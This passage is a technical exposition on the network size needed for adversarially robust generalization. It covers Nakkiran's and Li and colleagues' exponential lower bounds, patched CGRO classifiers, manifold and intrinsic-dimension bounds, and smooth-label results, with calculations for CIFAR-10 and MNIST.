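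A training set of N independent draws contains both points with probability 1 − 2^(1−N), which is already 99.8% for N = 10. A classifier with zero robust training error on such a set gives the correct label throughout both balls, so its robust test error is also zero. The robust training error cannot be positive but vanishing either, because a successful attack on a or b makes it at least that point's share of the training set, which is close to 1/2 for large N. No CGRO classifier of any size exists for such a training set, so the theorem is false as stated.

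### The condition that the theorem needs

Patching can remove all of g's vulnerability if the training balls cover the points that g misclassifies. For f to be a CGRO classifier, a constant share of inputs must have an adversarial example for g that lies outside every training ball. This holds whenever a constant share of inputs is both vulnerable and more than 2δ from every training point, because the δ-ball around such an input does not touch any training ball.

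Let v be the robust test error of g, and let β be the largest probability that a fresh input falls within 2δ of any one fixed point. At most a share Nβ of fresh inputs lies within 2δ of some training point, so

$$\mathcal{L}^{\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)\ge v-N\beta.$$

For the network h, the distance 2δ becomes R + δ, which can be made arbitrarily close to 2δ. The theorem holds if v is constant and Nβ tends to zero. In the two-point example, β is 1/2 and the bound is vacuous for every N.

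The condition is plausible in high dimension because a ball of fixed radius usually contains very little of the distribution. For inputs spread uniformly over the cube [0, 1]^d, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2δ has probability at most (4δ)^d. With δ = 8/255, d = 3,072 and N = 50,000, Nβ is below 10^(−2,764). Images are far from uniform, so this figure overstates the case, but under a uniform distribution Nβ is small even in far fewer dimensions. With the same radius and sample size, it is about 0.00005 in ten dimensions. In five dimensions it exceeds 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

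CIFAR-10 seems to satisfy the condition. In Yang and colleagues' control with random labels, training images with different labels were about 4δ or more apart. Any two images have a nine in ten chance of getting different labels when ten labels are assigned at random, so if several pairs were closer than 2δ, at least one of them would almost certainly have had different labels. Nearly all the training balls are therefore probably disjoint, even within a class. If test images are about as far from training images as training images are from one another, few test balls touch a training ball.

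This allows a rough prediction of how f would perform on CIFAR-10. Patching the ordinarily trained network of Raghunathan and colleagues would give perfect robust training accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, but robust test accuracy would stay at about 3.5%, compared with 45.8% for their adversarially trained network. Li and Li conjectured in 2023 that adversarial training converges to something similar to f. Adversarial training also makes the predictions around many unseen images robust, so if the conjecture is right, the clean classifier g inside the trained network must already be robust on nearly half of the unseen images, unlike an ordinary network. The theorem allows such a g, since it requires only that the robust test error of g stay above some constant.

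## Why robust generalization can require exponentially many parameters

Outside the training balls, the patched classifier remains vulnerable wherever the clean classifier was. In the one-dimensional examples, moving a few switches removed this remaining vulnerability without making the classifier larger. For some high-dimensional data sets, no network of moderate size can remove it. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gave early examples of tasks in which a simple classifier is accurate and a robust classifier exists, but no simple classifier is robust. Li and colleagues later proved a version for ReLU networks, in which the number of parameters needed for robustness grows exponentially with the dimension d.

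### A clue that an attacker can erase

In one of Nakkiran's examples, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each of the d coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear, such as the sign of the sum of the coordinates. For d = 40,000, the sum averages 800y with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong only about three times in 100,000. But an attacker with ℓ∞ radius 1/2 can shift the sum by 20,000, enough to flip its sign. Every linear classifier has a robust test error of at least about 11% at this radius. Rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding removes the perturbation. This takes only a few ReLU units per coordinate, so the robust classifier in this example is only slightly larger than the simple one.

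Nakkiran's other example has an exponential gap. Let z be a uniformly random string of d − 1 bits, let g be a function that assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every such string, and let the input be

$$x=(\delta\,g(z),\,z).$$

The attacker has ℓ∞ radius δ < 1/2. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate makes no errors on clean data, but the attacker can make that coordinate 0 for every input by subtracting δ whenever the label is 1. A robust classifier must therefore compute g(z) from z. One such classifier rounds the perturbed z, which recovers the original bits because δ < 1/2, and then looks up the label in a table of all 2^(d−1) strings.

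If g is random, it is very unlikely that any program much shorter than the table can approximate it. For d = 31, the table has 2^30 entries, or about a billion. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fixed program agrees with a random table on at least 51% of the entries with probability at most exp(−214,748), which is about 2^(−309,800). There are fewer than 2^300,000 programs shorter than 300,000 bits, so the probability that any of them reaches 51% is below 2^(−9,800). More generally, Nakkiran shows that every classifier whose running time is below some exponential bound has a robust test error close to 1/2.

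He calls the first coordinate an "easy but fragile" feature, and concedes that a function as hard as g is unlikely to occur in nature. But his argument only requires g to be hard for the class of classifiers in use, such as networks of a certain size. The classes in his example are separated, since inputs with different labels have different strings z and are therefore at least 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Li and colleagues nevertheless say that earlier hardness results, including this one, did not take the separation between classes into account. The 2022 theorem adds a bound on the number of parameters that holds even when weights have unlimited precision and programs can no longer be counted.

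### Arbitrary labels on a grid

Li and colleagues begin with a simpler result. Suppose the inputs form a grid in the cube [0, 1]^d with spacing 2ε, and the labels are arbitrary. Any two grid points are at least 2ε apart, so the classes are separated however the points are labeled. If networks of a given size can classify all such data sets, they can label the whole grid in every possible way. The bound on VC dimension then implies that the networks must have size of order (2ε)^(−d/2), up to a factor of √(d log(1/2ε)).

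This bound applies to clean accuracy as well as robustness, so it cannot explain a gap between them. The main theorem therefore gives the classifier a clue like Nakkiran's. Let K = ⌊1/(2ε)⌋, which is 1/(2ε) rounded down. A grid in the first d − 1 coordinates has K positions per coordinate and G = K^(d−1) points in all. Let φ assign a label, −1 or +1, to each grid point. The input for the grid point (i₁, …, i_{d−1}), where each index runs from 1 to K, is

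$$x=\Big(\frac{i_1}{K},\,\dots,\,\frac{i_{d-1}}{K},\;\frac12+s\,\varphi(i_1,\dots,i_{d-1})\Big),\qquad 0<s<\delta<\varepsilon .$$

The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for positive inputs and slightly below it for negative ones, so the linear function x_d − 1/2 classifies the clean data perfectly for every φ. Li and colleagues add that an efficient algorithm can learn a separating hyperplane with clean test error β from about d/β² examples.

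Different inputs differ by at least 1/K ≥ 2ε in one of the first d − 1 coordinates, so the classes are 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm. As δ < ε, the distance-based function f* from the opening section is a robust classifier. But the attacker can move the last coordinate of every input to exactly 1/2. The result is the projected grid point

$$\tilde x=\Big(\frac{i_1}{K},\,\dots,\,\frac{i_{d-1}}{K},\,\frac12\Big),$$

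which carries no trace of the label. A classifier that is robust on the original input must still return φ(i₁, …, i_{d−1}) here. It must therefore reproduce φ from the grid position alone.

### Four points and sixteen labelings

For d = 3 and 2ε = 1/2, the grid has K = 2 positions per coordinate. The four projected points are the corners of a square, with first and second coordinates 1/2 or 1, and they have 2^4 = 16 possible labelings. Let δ = 0.1 and s = 0.05. The plane x₃ = 1/2 separates the clean classes for all 16 labelings, whereas the robust classifier depends on the labeling:

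| Labeling of the four corners | Number of labelings | A robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2 | Constant |
| One corner differs from the other three | 8 | A line that cuts off the corner |
| Two neighbouring corners differ from the other two | 4 | A line between the two pairs |
| Diagonally opposite corners share a label | 2 | No single line works |

A linear classifier can thus be robust for 14 of the 16 labelings. For the other two, the sign of |x₁ − x₂| − 1/4, or its opposite, is robust. The expression is −1/4 on one diagonal and +1/4 on the other, and an attacker with radius 0.1 can change it by at most 0.2, too little to flip its sign. The absolute value takes two ReLU units, since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z).

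Four points need very little extra capacity, but the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. With two positions per coordinate, d = 31 gives more than a billion points.

### Zero robust test error

Suppose that for every φ, some network with at most M parameters has zero robust test error on the corresponding data. Each of these networks returns the right label at every projected grid point. The projected points are the same for all φ, so the class of networks with at most M parameters can label these G points in all 2^G ways. The VC dimension of this class is therefore at least G = K^(d−1).

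*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) proves that a ReLU architecture with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order WL log W, and constructs networks that nearly reach this bound. The VC dimension is therefore at most polynomial in the number of parameters, so a VC dimension of K^(d−1) requires a number of parameters exponential in d whenever K is at least 2.

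### Allowing a share α of errors

A network with a small positive robust test error may fail on some grid points, and these points may differ for different φ. The class then need not produce every labeling of the grid, so the previous argument no longer works. Li and colleagues fix it by counting the same objects in two ways. For simplicity, let G be even. Let all G inputs be equally likely, and suppose that for every φ some network has robust test error at most α.

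1. For each φ, the network labels at least (1 − α)G projected points correctly. From these points we can choose at least $\binom{(1-\alpha)G}{G/2}$ sets containing half the grid, each with its correct labels.
2. The same set with the same labels can arise from at most 2^(G/2) different φ, because only the labels on the other half of the grid are free. There are 2^G choices of φ, so the networks produce at least $2^{G/2}\binom{(1-\alpha)G}{G/2}$ different labeled sets.
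3. The grid has $\binom{G}{G/2}$ sets of this size. The number of labelings that the networks produce on at least one of these sets is therefore at least

$$2^{G/2}\binom{(1-\alpha)G}{G/2}\Big/\binom{G}{G/2}\;\ge\;\big(2(1-2\alpha)\big)^{G/2}.$$

For α = 0.1 this is 1.6^(G/2), or about 1.265^G. On the square, where G = 4, allowing one error per labeling gives α = 1/4. Each of the 16 labelings then gives at least 3 correctly labeled pairs of corners. A labeled pair can arise from at most 4 labelings, so there are at least 16 × 3/4 = 12 distinct labeled pairs. The square has 6 pairs of corners, so some pair appears with at least 2 of its 4 possible labelings.

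The proof uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma to turn the number of labelings into a lower bound on the VC dimension. A class of VC dimension v ≤ V can give V points at most (eV/v)^v labelings. If v were at most V/10, the class could produce at most (10e)^(V/10) labelings, or about 1.39^V. The count above gave at least 1.6^V, so v must exceed V/10, which is G/20 because V = G/2. Allowing 10% errors therefore lowers the required VC dimension only from K^(d−1) to K^(d−1)/20.

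Li and Li use a shorter count in their 2025 version of the theorem. If a network fails on at most αG points, its labeling of the grid differs from φ in at most αG places. One labeling can therefore serve only the φ that are this close to it. There are at most 2^(H(α)G) of these, where H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α) is the binary entropy. The networks must then produce at least

$$2^{G}/2^{H(\alpha)G}=2^{(1-H(\alpha))G}$$

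labelings of the grid. For α = 0.1, H(α) is about 0.47, and the bound is about 1.445^G. Li and Li use a cruder estimate than the entropy, which works only for fairly small α. With the entropy, the argument covers every α below 1/2, because H(α) is then below 1. For the hardest labelings, networks far below exponential size can hardly do better than guessing, as in Nakkiran's example.

### Where the exponent (d − 1)/6 comes from

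The bound of Bartlett and colleagues applies to a single architecture with adjustable weights, but the networks for different φ may differ in depth and width. Li and colleagues therefore construct an "enveloping network" that contains all of them. It has about M layers of M units each, with M² connections between neighbouring layers, so the total number of connections is of order M³.

Any network with at most M parameters fits inside the envelope. Unused connections get weight zero, and if the network is shallower than the envelope, the envelope's extra layers copy its hidden values. Copying works because hidden values are never negative after a ReLU, so another ReLU leaves them unchanged.

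By the quadratic bound from the section on robust memorization, the envelope's VC dimension is at most of order M⁶, and it must be at least G/20. Hence

$$M=\Omega\big(K^{(d-1)/6}\big).$$

The factor 6 comes from the proof technique rather than from the problem. The envelope has only about M layers, so the sharper bound WL log W gives M⁴ log M instead of M⁶. (The 2022 paper prints the VC bound as W log(WL), which is too small for deep networks, but its exponent corresponds to W².)

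The envelope is also unnecessary. There are at most about (M + d)^(2M) ways to arrange M connections, and the logarithm of this number is small compared with M² when M is large, so allowing all these architectures leaves the VC dimension at order M². For 32-bit weights, the earlier count of weight settings gives a stronger bound. With α = 0.1, a fixed architecture must produce at least 2^(0.53G) labelings, so M is at least G/61.

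| Way of counting | Most that M parameters allow | Required M, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope, VC dimension at most W² | M⁶ | K^((d−1)/6) |
| Envelope, VC dimension at most WL log W | M⁴ log M | K^((d−1)/4) |
| All architectures without an envelope | M² | K^((d−1)/2) |
| One architecture with 32-bit weights | 32M bits | K^(d−1) |

Exponentially many parameters are also enough. Placing the simple ℓ∞ bumps from the section on robust memorization around the positive grid points takes at most about 6dG parameters. For arbitrary separated classes in the cube, Li and colleagues obtain zero robust test error by approximating f* with a ReLU network. At radius δ = cε, with c between 0 and 1, this network uses about ((1 − c)ε)^(−d) parameters, up to lower-order factors.

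The same lower bound holds in the ℓ2 norm if we replace the grid with a different set of points. We fill the cube [0, 1]^(d−1) with points at least 2ε apart until no more fit. Balls of radius 2ε around these points then cover the cube. When d is 14 or more, the unit ball in d−1 dimensions has volume below 1, so comparing volumes shows that there are at least (2ε)^(−(d−1)) points. The counting stays the same.

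### What the theorem states

For a small constant ε, Theorem 4.3 of Li and colleagues gives a size threshold M_d of order (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) for every dimension d. In symbols, it states that

$$\forall d\;\;\forall c\in(0,1)\;\;\exists\,(A,B)\;\;\forall P\;\;\forall f\in\mathcal F_{M_d}:\quad \mathcal L_P^{c\varepsilon}(f)\ge C_1\mu_0 .$$

Here 𝓕_{M_d} is the set of ReLU networks with at most M_d parameters. The sets A and B contain the positive and negative inputs. They are 2ε apart, and a hyperplane separates them. P ranges over the distributions on A and B that are μ₀-balanced, a condition explained below. C₁ is a universal constant.

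There is a single labeling φ, fixed before the network is chosen, for which no network below the threshold is robust. The proof assumes that every φ has its own robust network and derives that M must then be large. If M is too small, at least one φ therefore has no robust network, but the proof does not identify which one.

The theorem allows small networks to be robust on some separated data. For instance, if φ depends only on whether i₁ is in the upper or lower half of its range, a linear function of x₁ is robust. But the entropy count shows that such labelings are rare, because networks far below the threshold produce so few labelings that they can be robust on only a tiny share of the 2^G functions φ. A randomly chosen φ is therefore almost certainly hard, but the labels of photographs may not be, because they are not random.

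The bound also holds for arbitrarily small perturbation radii δ, because the data may depend on the radius and the clue s only has to be smaller than δ. For fixed data, the hyperplane at 1/2 is robust with d + 1 parameters if δ is below s, but the hard labelings require exponentially many if δ is above s. In robust memorization, by contrast, the known upper bounds on the number of parameters fall as the ratio δ/ε falls, for every separated training set.

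### Unequal probabilities

The counting argument shows that every network below the threshold fails on at least a fraction α of the grid points. These failures would have little effect on the robust test error if nearly all the probability were on a few thousand other points, which a small network could memorize.

Li and colleagues exclude this case by requiring P to be μ₀-balanced, which means that P gives every set of inputs at least μ₀ times its probability under the uniform distribution. Each grid point then has probability at least μ₀/G, so the failures have total probability at least αμ₀. With α = 0.1, the guaranteed error is 10% under the uniform distribution, for which μ₀ = 1. If only 1% of the inputs come uniformly from the grid and the other 99% concentrate on a few of its points, μ₀ is about 0.01 and the guaranteed error is only about 0.1%.

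The condition is hard to satisfy in high dimension because the distribution must give some weight to every combination of grid positions. For images, nearly all such combinations of pixel values would look like random noise.

### Other classes of models

The only property of ReLU networks that the lower bound uses is that their VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Theorem 4.5 of Li and colleagues therefore extends the bound to every model class with this property. If a class with n parameters has VC dimension at most n^k, then n must be at least about K^((d−1)/k). The theorem covers feedforward networks with sigmoid or piecewise polynomial activations.

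A convolutional network uses the same weight in many places, but it is a special case of a network that gives each connection its own weight. The theorem therefore applies to it too, so it needs exponentially many connections, even if it has fewer distinct weights. Changing the activation function does not avoid the bound either.

Requiring a polynomial VC dimension still excludes some families of classifiers with few parameters. The classifiers sgn(sin(ax)) have a single parameter a but infinite VC dimension, so they can label arbitrarily many suitably chosen points in every possible way. This is possible because the digits of a can store unlimited information. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, it is impossible, and counting the classifiers directly again gives a lower bound on the number of parameters.

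### The 2025 version

Theorem 4.7 of Li and Li replaces linear separability with the assumptions behind the CGRO classifier. It states that for some distribution that meets these assumptions, every network below an exponential size has robust test error above a constant.

The 2022 grid already proves this statement because it satisfies the assumptions. Its inputs lie in a cube, and its classes are at least 2ε > 2δ apart. The hyperplane at 1/2 has zero clean test error, but an attacker can push every input across it because s < δ. The lower bound then follows from the earlier count.

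Li and Li's own proof is meant to be more general. It starts from a given clean classifier and places the hard data along its decision boundary. A ReLU network with n hidden units is linear on each of at most 2^n regions, so the proof picks a region where the boundary is flat and fills that piece of the boundary with points 2δ apart. It then shifts each point slightly to one side or the other according to an arbitrary label.

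The proof does not justify its claim that the flat piece has room for exponentially many points. A network of polynomial size can have a boundary that zigzags slightly in every coordinate, with each flat piece less than 2δ across, so that each piece holds only one point. The argument therefore does not show that hard data exist along the boundary of every clean classifier, although this gap does not affect the theorem as stated.

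The theorem states a threshold of Ω(exp(d)), but the proof ends with the weaker exp(Ω(d)). For example, when 2ε = 0.212, the 2022 threshold is roughly exp(0.26d), far below exp(d) in high dimension.

All three network sizes in Li and Li's comparison can be calculated for the grid. The clean classifier x_d − 1/2 has d + 1 parameters. Adding ℓ∞ patches around N training points takes about 6Nd more parameters, reduces robust training error to zero and keeps clean test error at zero. The patches can be small enough to avoid the δ-ball around every other grid point, so the attack still succeeds on every unseen input. If the grid points are equally likely, the robust test error is at least 1 − N/G.

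For polynomial N, this error tends to 1 as d grows. The patched network is therefore a polynomial-size CGRO classifier, while robust generalization requires exponential size if φ is one of the hard labelings. A learner would also need the labels of most grid points to reproduce a random φ, so having too few examples can prevent robust generalization here, as can having too few parameters.

### The formula at CIFAR-10's dimension

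With d = 3,072 and the separation 2ε = 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the expression in the 2022 theorem is

$$(2\varepsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}=0.212^{-3071/6}\approx 10^{345},$$

without the constant factor. The count without an envelope would give about 10^1034. (The printed construction rounds 1/0.212 = 4.72 down to K = 4, which lowers 10^345 to 10^308. A grid that starts at 0 has room for a fifth position per coordinate and so avoids the loss.)

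This is not an estimate of the size that CIFAR-10 requires. The formula uses the separation only as the spacing of an artificial grid. The theorem states only that some datasets with this separation are hard, and on others a linear classifier can be robust. To be hard in the same way, CIFAR-10 would need something like an arbitrary label for each of 4^3071 pixel combinations, plus a clue to the label in one coordinate, which the attack can erase.

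People also classify most slightly perturbed photographs correctly, and no brain has close to 10^345 connections. If human performance is a fair standard, the labels of photographs follow a much simpler rule than a random φ, and such structure in the data can reduce the network size required.

MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Yang and colleagues measured a separation of 0.737. For these values, the same expression gives about 10^17 parameters. No existing network is that large, yet Schmidt and colleagues obtained about 90% robust test accuracy on MNIST.

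## How assumptions about the data change the required size

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of structure that could make data easier to classify robustly than the hard labelings of the grid. The inputs may fill only a small part of the space of pixel values, or the labeling rule may be simple.

### Separation without further structure

If we assume only that the classes are 2ε apart, even clean classification can require a network of exponential size. This follows from the earlier result on arbitrary grid labels (Theorem 3.4 of Li and colleagues). Their Theorem 3.3 uses a network that approximates the distance-based classifier f* to show that exponential size is also enough for robustness at any radius δ < ε.

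To see how close the approximation must be, suppose an attacker moves a positive input by at most δ, to x′. Then d(x′, A) is at most δ, and d(x′, A) + d(x′, B) is at least 2ε. Hence

$$f^*(x')=1-\frac{2\,d(x',A)}{d(x',A)+d(x',B)}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Likewise, f* is at most −(1 − δ/ε) for negative inputs. A network that differs from f* by less than 1 − δ/ε everywhere has the correct sign throughout every δ-ball. Since f* changes by at most 1/ε per unit of distance, the network can interpolate between values stored on a grid with spacing of order ε − δ, which has about (ε − δ)^(−d) points in the cube. With ε = 0.106 and δ = 0.031, as measured on CIFAR-10, this is about 10^3456, ignoring constants. The number grows without limit as δ approaches ε, because the decision boundary must then run almost exactly halfway between the classes.

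### A linear margin

A network does not need exponential size if a hyperplane separates the classes with a margin greater than δ, meaning that every input is more than δ from the hyperplane in ℓ∞ distance. Let the classifier be the sign of w·x + b. An attacker with ℓ∞ radius δ can change w·x by at most δ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The margin condition makes |w·x + b| larger than δ‖w‖₁ for every input, so the attacker cannot change the sign. The classifier therefore has zero robust test error with d + 1 parameters.

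The grid data with a clue in the last coordinate are linearly separable and their classes are far apart, but the margin of any separating hyperplane is small. In the square from the previous section, diagonally opposite corners share a label, s = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Any two of the four inputs are at least 0.5 apart. The midpoint of the two positive inputs lies above the centre of the square at x₃ = 0.55, and the midpoint of the two negative inputs lies directly below it at x₃ = 0.45. If a hyperplane separates the classes and every input is at least m away from it, then the two midpoints are also at least m away, on opposite sides. The midpoints are only 0.1 apart, so m is at most 0.05, half the attack radius.

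Separation depends only on the distance between individual inputs, while the linear margin also depends on the distance between their averages. A hard labeling cannot have a linear margin above δ, because the separating hyperplane would then be a small robust classifier. Assuming such a margin is too strong for photographs, since linear classifiers on raw pixels are inaccurate even on clean CIFAR-10 images.

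### Inputs on a low-dimensional manifold

A k-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like ordinary k-dimensional space near each of its points. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. If we photograph an object while turning it about one axis, the images form a curve, so k = 1 no matter how many pixels the camera has.

Theorem 5.5 of Li and colleagues applies to classes that lie on such a manifold inside the cube and are 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Up to logarithmic factors, a network with

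$$\Big(\frac{\varepsilon-\delta}{\sqrt d}\Big)^{-\tilde k},\qquad \tilde k=O(k\log d),$$

parameters is robust. The theorem assumes that the manifold does not bend too sharply and that simple piecewise polynomials can serve as weights for blending functions on neighbouring patches. The proof has four main steps.

1. Cover the manifold with small balls, each of which cuts out a nearly flat patch.
2. Project each patch linearly to k̃ dimensions. A theorem of Baraniuk and Wakin guarantees a projection that nearly preserves the distances within the patch, apart from a common scale factor.
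3. Approximate f* on each projected patch as in Theorem 3.3, with k̃ in place of d. The projection shrinks distances, which can make f* steeper by a factor of up to about √d.
4. Blend the approximations with weights that add up to 1 at every point of the manifold.

Li and colleagues summarize the bound as exp(O(k)), but the exponent also contains a factor log d from k̃ and another from √d. For CIFAR-10, taking k = 25, using natural logarithms and setting all constants to 1, the full bound is about 10^576. This is much smaller than 10^3456 but still far too large to build.

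### Perturbations that leave the manifold

The theorem also uses a weaker notion of robustness, in which an attack counts only if the perturbed input x′ also lies on the manifold. An ordinary attack can change the pixels in any direction, and almost all directions lead away from a 25-dimensional set in a 3,072-dimensional space. The network approximates f* only on the manifold, so the theorem gives no guarantee against attacks that leave it.

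Even in two dimensions, it matters whether an attack can move inputs off the line that contains the data. Suppose all inputs lie on the horizontal axis, at least ε from the origin, and are labeled by the sign of x₁. A classifier that predicts the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ withstands every attack along the axis with a radius below ε. But an attack that can leave the axis can flip the prediction at x₁ = ε by lowering x₂ by only ε/50.

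Low dimension still helps against ordinary pixel attacks if we choose a different network. The following construction is not in the paper and uses only the simple ℓ∞ bumps from the section on robust memorization. We choose a distance r < 2(ε − δ) and points a₁, …, aₙ in the positive class such that every positive input lies within r of one of them. Around each aᵢ we place a bump that equals 1 up to distance δ + r and 0 at distance 2ε − δ or more. If an attacker moves a positive input by at most δ, it stays within δ + r of some aᵢ, whose bump equals 1. A negative input moved by at most δ stays at least 2ε − δ from every aᵢ, so all bumps are 0. The sum of the bumps minus 1/2 is therefore robust in every pixel direction, with about 6dn parameters.

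If the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold and r is small compared with the scale on which the manifold bends, then n is at most C_k V / r^k, where V is the manifold's volume and C_k depends only on k. Li and colleagues derive this bound for their own covering. The exponent is then k rather than k log d, although V may also grow with d. For CIFAR-10, both V and n are unknown.

### Lower bounds that depend on k

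Low dimension does not remove the exponential cost altogether. Theorem 5.8 of Li and colleagues states that on a k-dimensional manifold, some separated classes require a network of size

$$\Omega\Big(\big(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d/k}\big)^{-k/2}\Big).$$

The theorem assumes non-negative Ricci curvature, which ensures that balls on the manifold have no more volume than balls of the same radius in flat space. The proof fills the manifold with points at least 2ε√d apart in the ℓ2 norm, which guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of at least 2ε. It then allows arbitrary labels on these points and counts the possible labelings, as in the grid case.

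Because these points contain no clue to the label and the proof never uses the attacker, the bound also applies to clean test error. The theorem therefore does not establish a gap between clean and robust classification. To establish one, we can place the grid with its clue in the first k coordinates and fix the remaining d − k at 1/2. The clean data are still linearly separable, and the attack stays within a flat k-dimensional set, so the threshold from the previous section applies with k in place of d.

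At k = 25 and 2ε = 0.212, the published expression (2ε)^(−(k−1)/6) falls from 10^345 to about 500. The sharper count without an envelope gives about 10^8. If each weight has 32 bits and the grid has four positions per coordinate, the hardest labelings still require about 5 trillion parameters, which is very large but no longer impossible.

### CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from the distances between neighbouring images. In k dimensions, the number of points within distance r of an image grows like r^k. When k is large, a small increase in distance therefore takes in many more neighbours. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from q neighbours is

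$$\hat k=\Big[\text{average over images of }\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}\ln\frac{T_q}{T_j}\Big]^{-1}.$$

If the q-th neighbour is typically 4% farther away than the nearer ones, the estimated dimension is about 25. To check the method, Pope and colleagues applied it to images from a generator with 10 free inputs and obtained values around 10.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 estimates and the resulting values of the expression in Theorem 5.8. The last column uses 2ε = 16/255, the smallest separation compatible with robustness at radius 8/255.

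| Neighbours q | Estimated k | Expression at 2ε = 0.212 | Expression at 2ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0.0005 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.00005 | 18 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.00002 | 94 |
| 20 | 26 | 0.00002 | 145 |

At the measured separation, the bound is at most one parameter for every estimate of k, so it rules out no network. This is because the base 2ε√(d/k) falls below 1 only when k exceeds 138. At the smaller separation, the bound is at most 145 parameters. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, which fit the two-class theorems better, Pope and colleagues obtained average estimates between 11.4 and 18.3, for which the bound is at most about 7 parameters.

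The printed bound also omits constants that matter at this scale. The proof divides the manifold's volume by the volume of a k-dimensional ball, and restoring the constants multiplies the base by about 8.3. Even the values in the last column then fall far below 1 unless the manifold has a very large volume. The theorem also needs some condition on the volume, because a sphere with a diameter below 2ε contains no two points that are 2ε apart, so a constant classifier is enough for any separated classes on it.

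The estimates of k are also uncertain. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that photographs may not lie on or near a manifold. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) allows for several manifolds of different dimensions, so k can vary from image to image. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested common estimators on spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions. The maximum-likelihood method, of which Pope and colleagues use a corrected version, underestimated the dimension, increasingly so as it rose. The paper's new estimator recovered the correct dimensions, and it gave higher values than the other methods on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's.

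Underestimating k would matter a great deal because k is in the exponent. At 2ε = 16/255, doubling k from 25 to 50 raises the printed expression from 94 to about 50 million.

### Smooth labels

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, make assumptions about the labels instead and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They allow noisy labels and write η(x) for the probability that input x has label +1. The best clean classifier predicts whichever label is more probable. Their main theorem for classification assumes the following:

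- η has α bounded derivatives, and it differs from 1/2 by more than some ζ > 0 at every input.
- Inputs with different predicted labels are at least 2δ apart in the ℓ∞ norm.
- The inputs fill a region of the cube with a density bounded above and below.
- The radius δ is less than a third of q, where q is half the smallest distance between any two training inputs.

Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many networks with

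$$O\Big(\zeta^{-d/\alpha}\log\frac1\zeta+N\Big)$$

nonzero parameters that have zero adversarial training loss and generalize robustly. Their expected robust test error exceeds the best possible value by at most 3C((4 + 2C₀)δ)^d N, where C depends on the density and C₀ can be any number in (0, 1].

The construction resembles Li and Li's patched classifier. One part of the network approximates 2η − 1 to within 2ζ/3, which is close enough for the sign of its output to give the more probable label. Bumps then overwrite this output around each training point. Since the unpatched part is already robust, the patches do harm only around training points with noisy labels. The error bound is therefore essentially the share of inputs within 2δ of a training point. For inputs spread evenly over the cube, this share is negligible at CIFAR-10's N and d, as calculated for the patched classifier.

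Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (4δ)^d N for every solution that minimizes the training loss and has a size of the order above. But that bound is proportional to the error of the best clean classifier, so it is zero when the labels have no noise.

These results are consistent with the exponential lower bounds, which concern the hardest labelings. They show that a network can have zero training loss and still generalize robustly, but not that adversarial training finds such a network. Shi and colleagues prove only that these networks exist and leave open how an optimization algorithm could reach them.

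### How much smoothness the theorem needs

The required network size depends on the ratio d/α. With ζ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the factor ζ^(−d/α) is 10^1536 for two derivatives (α = 2), a million for 512 derivatives and 10 for 3,072. For a similar theorem on regression, Shi and colleagues note that the size no longer depends on d when α is of order d.

This holds only if we ignore the constants. Each of the N bumps has about 4d hidden units, so the second term is of order Nd. The first term comes from Yarotsky's approximation theorem, whose constant depends on d and α. His construction blends local polynomials on a grid with at least two positions per coordinate, so it has at least 2^d pieces. The theorem therefore does not prove that a polynomial size is enough in high dimension, even for very smooth labels.

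CIFAR-10 does not meet the condition on the radius either. In Yang and colleagues' control with random labels, two CIFAR-10 training images were 0.125 apart, so q is at most 0.0625 and δ would have to be below 0.021 instead of the usual 0.031. Shi and colleagues consider the condition easy to satisfy because N^(−1/d) is close to 1 for large d, but N^(−1/d) is only an upper limit on q. The condition keeps the bumps apart, and capping their sum within each class would probably make it unnecessary.

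The assumption about the density is harder to relax. A manifold of dimension k < d has no volume in the cube, so the theorem does not apply to inputs that lie exactly on one, and we cannot replace d by k in its size bound. The theorem also covers only perturbed inputs that stay in the region where inputs occur, much as Theorem 5.5 covers only those that stay on the manifold.

### Rules that are not smooth but still simple

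Smoothness excludes a checkerboard labeling, in which the label flips with every step on the grid along any of the first d − 1 coordinates. If the labels have no noise, the function 2η − 1 jumps between −1 and +1 over a distance of about 2ε, so some mixed derivative of order α must reach about (1/ε)^α.

Yarotsky's theorem requires derivatives of at most 1. We can meet this requirement by multiplying the function by ε^α, but the allowed approximation error must then shrink by the same factor. This changes the size bound from ζ^(−d/α) to ε^(−d)ζ^(−d/α), which is exponential in d however large α is.

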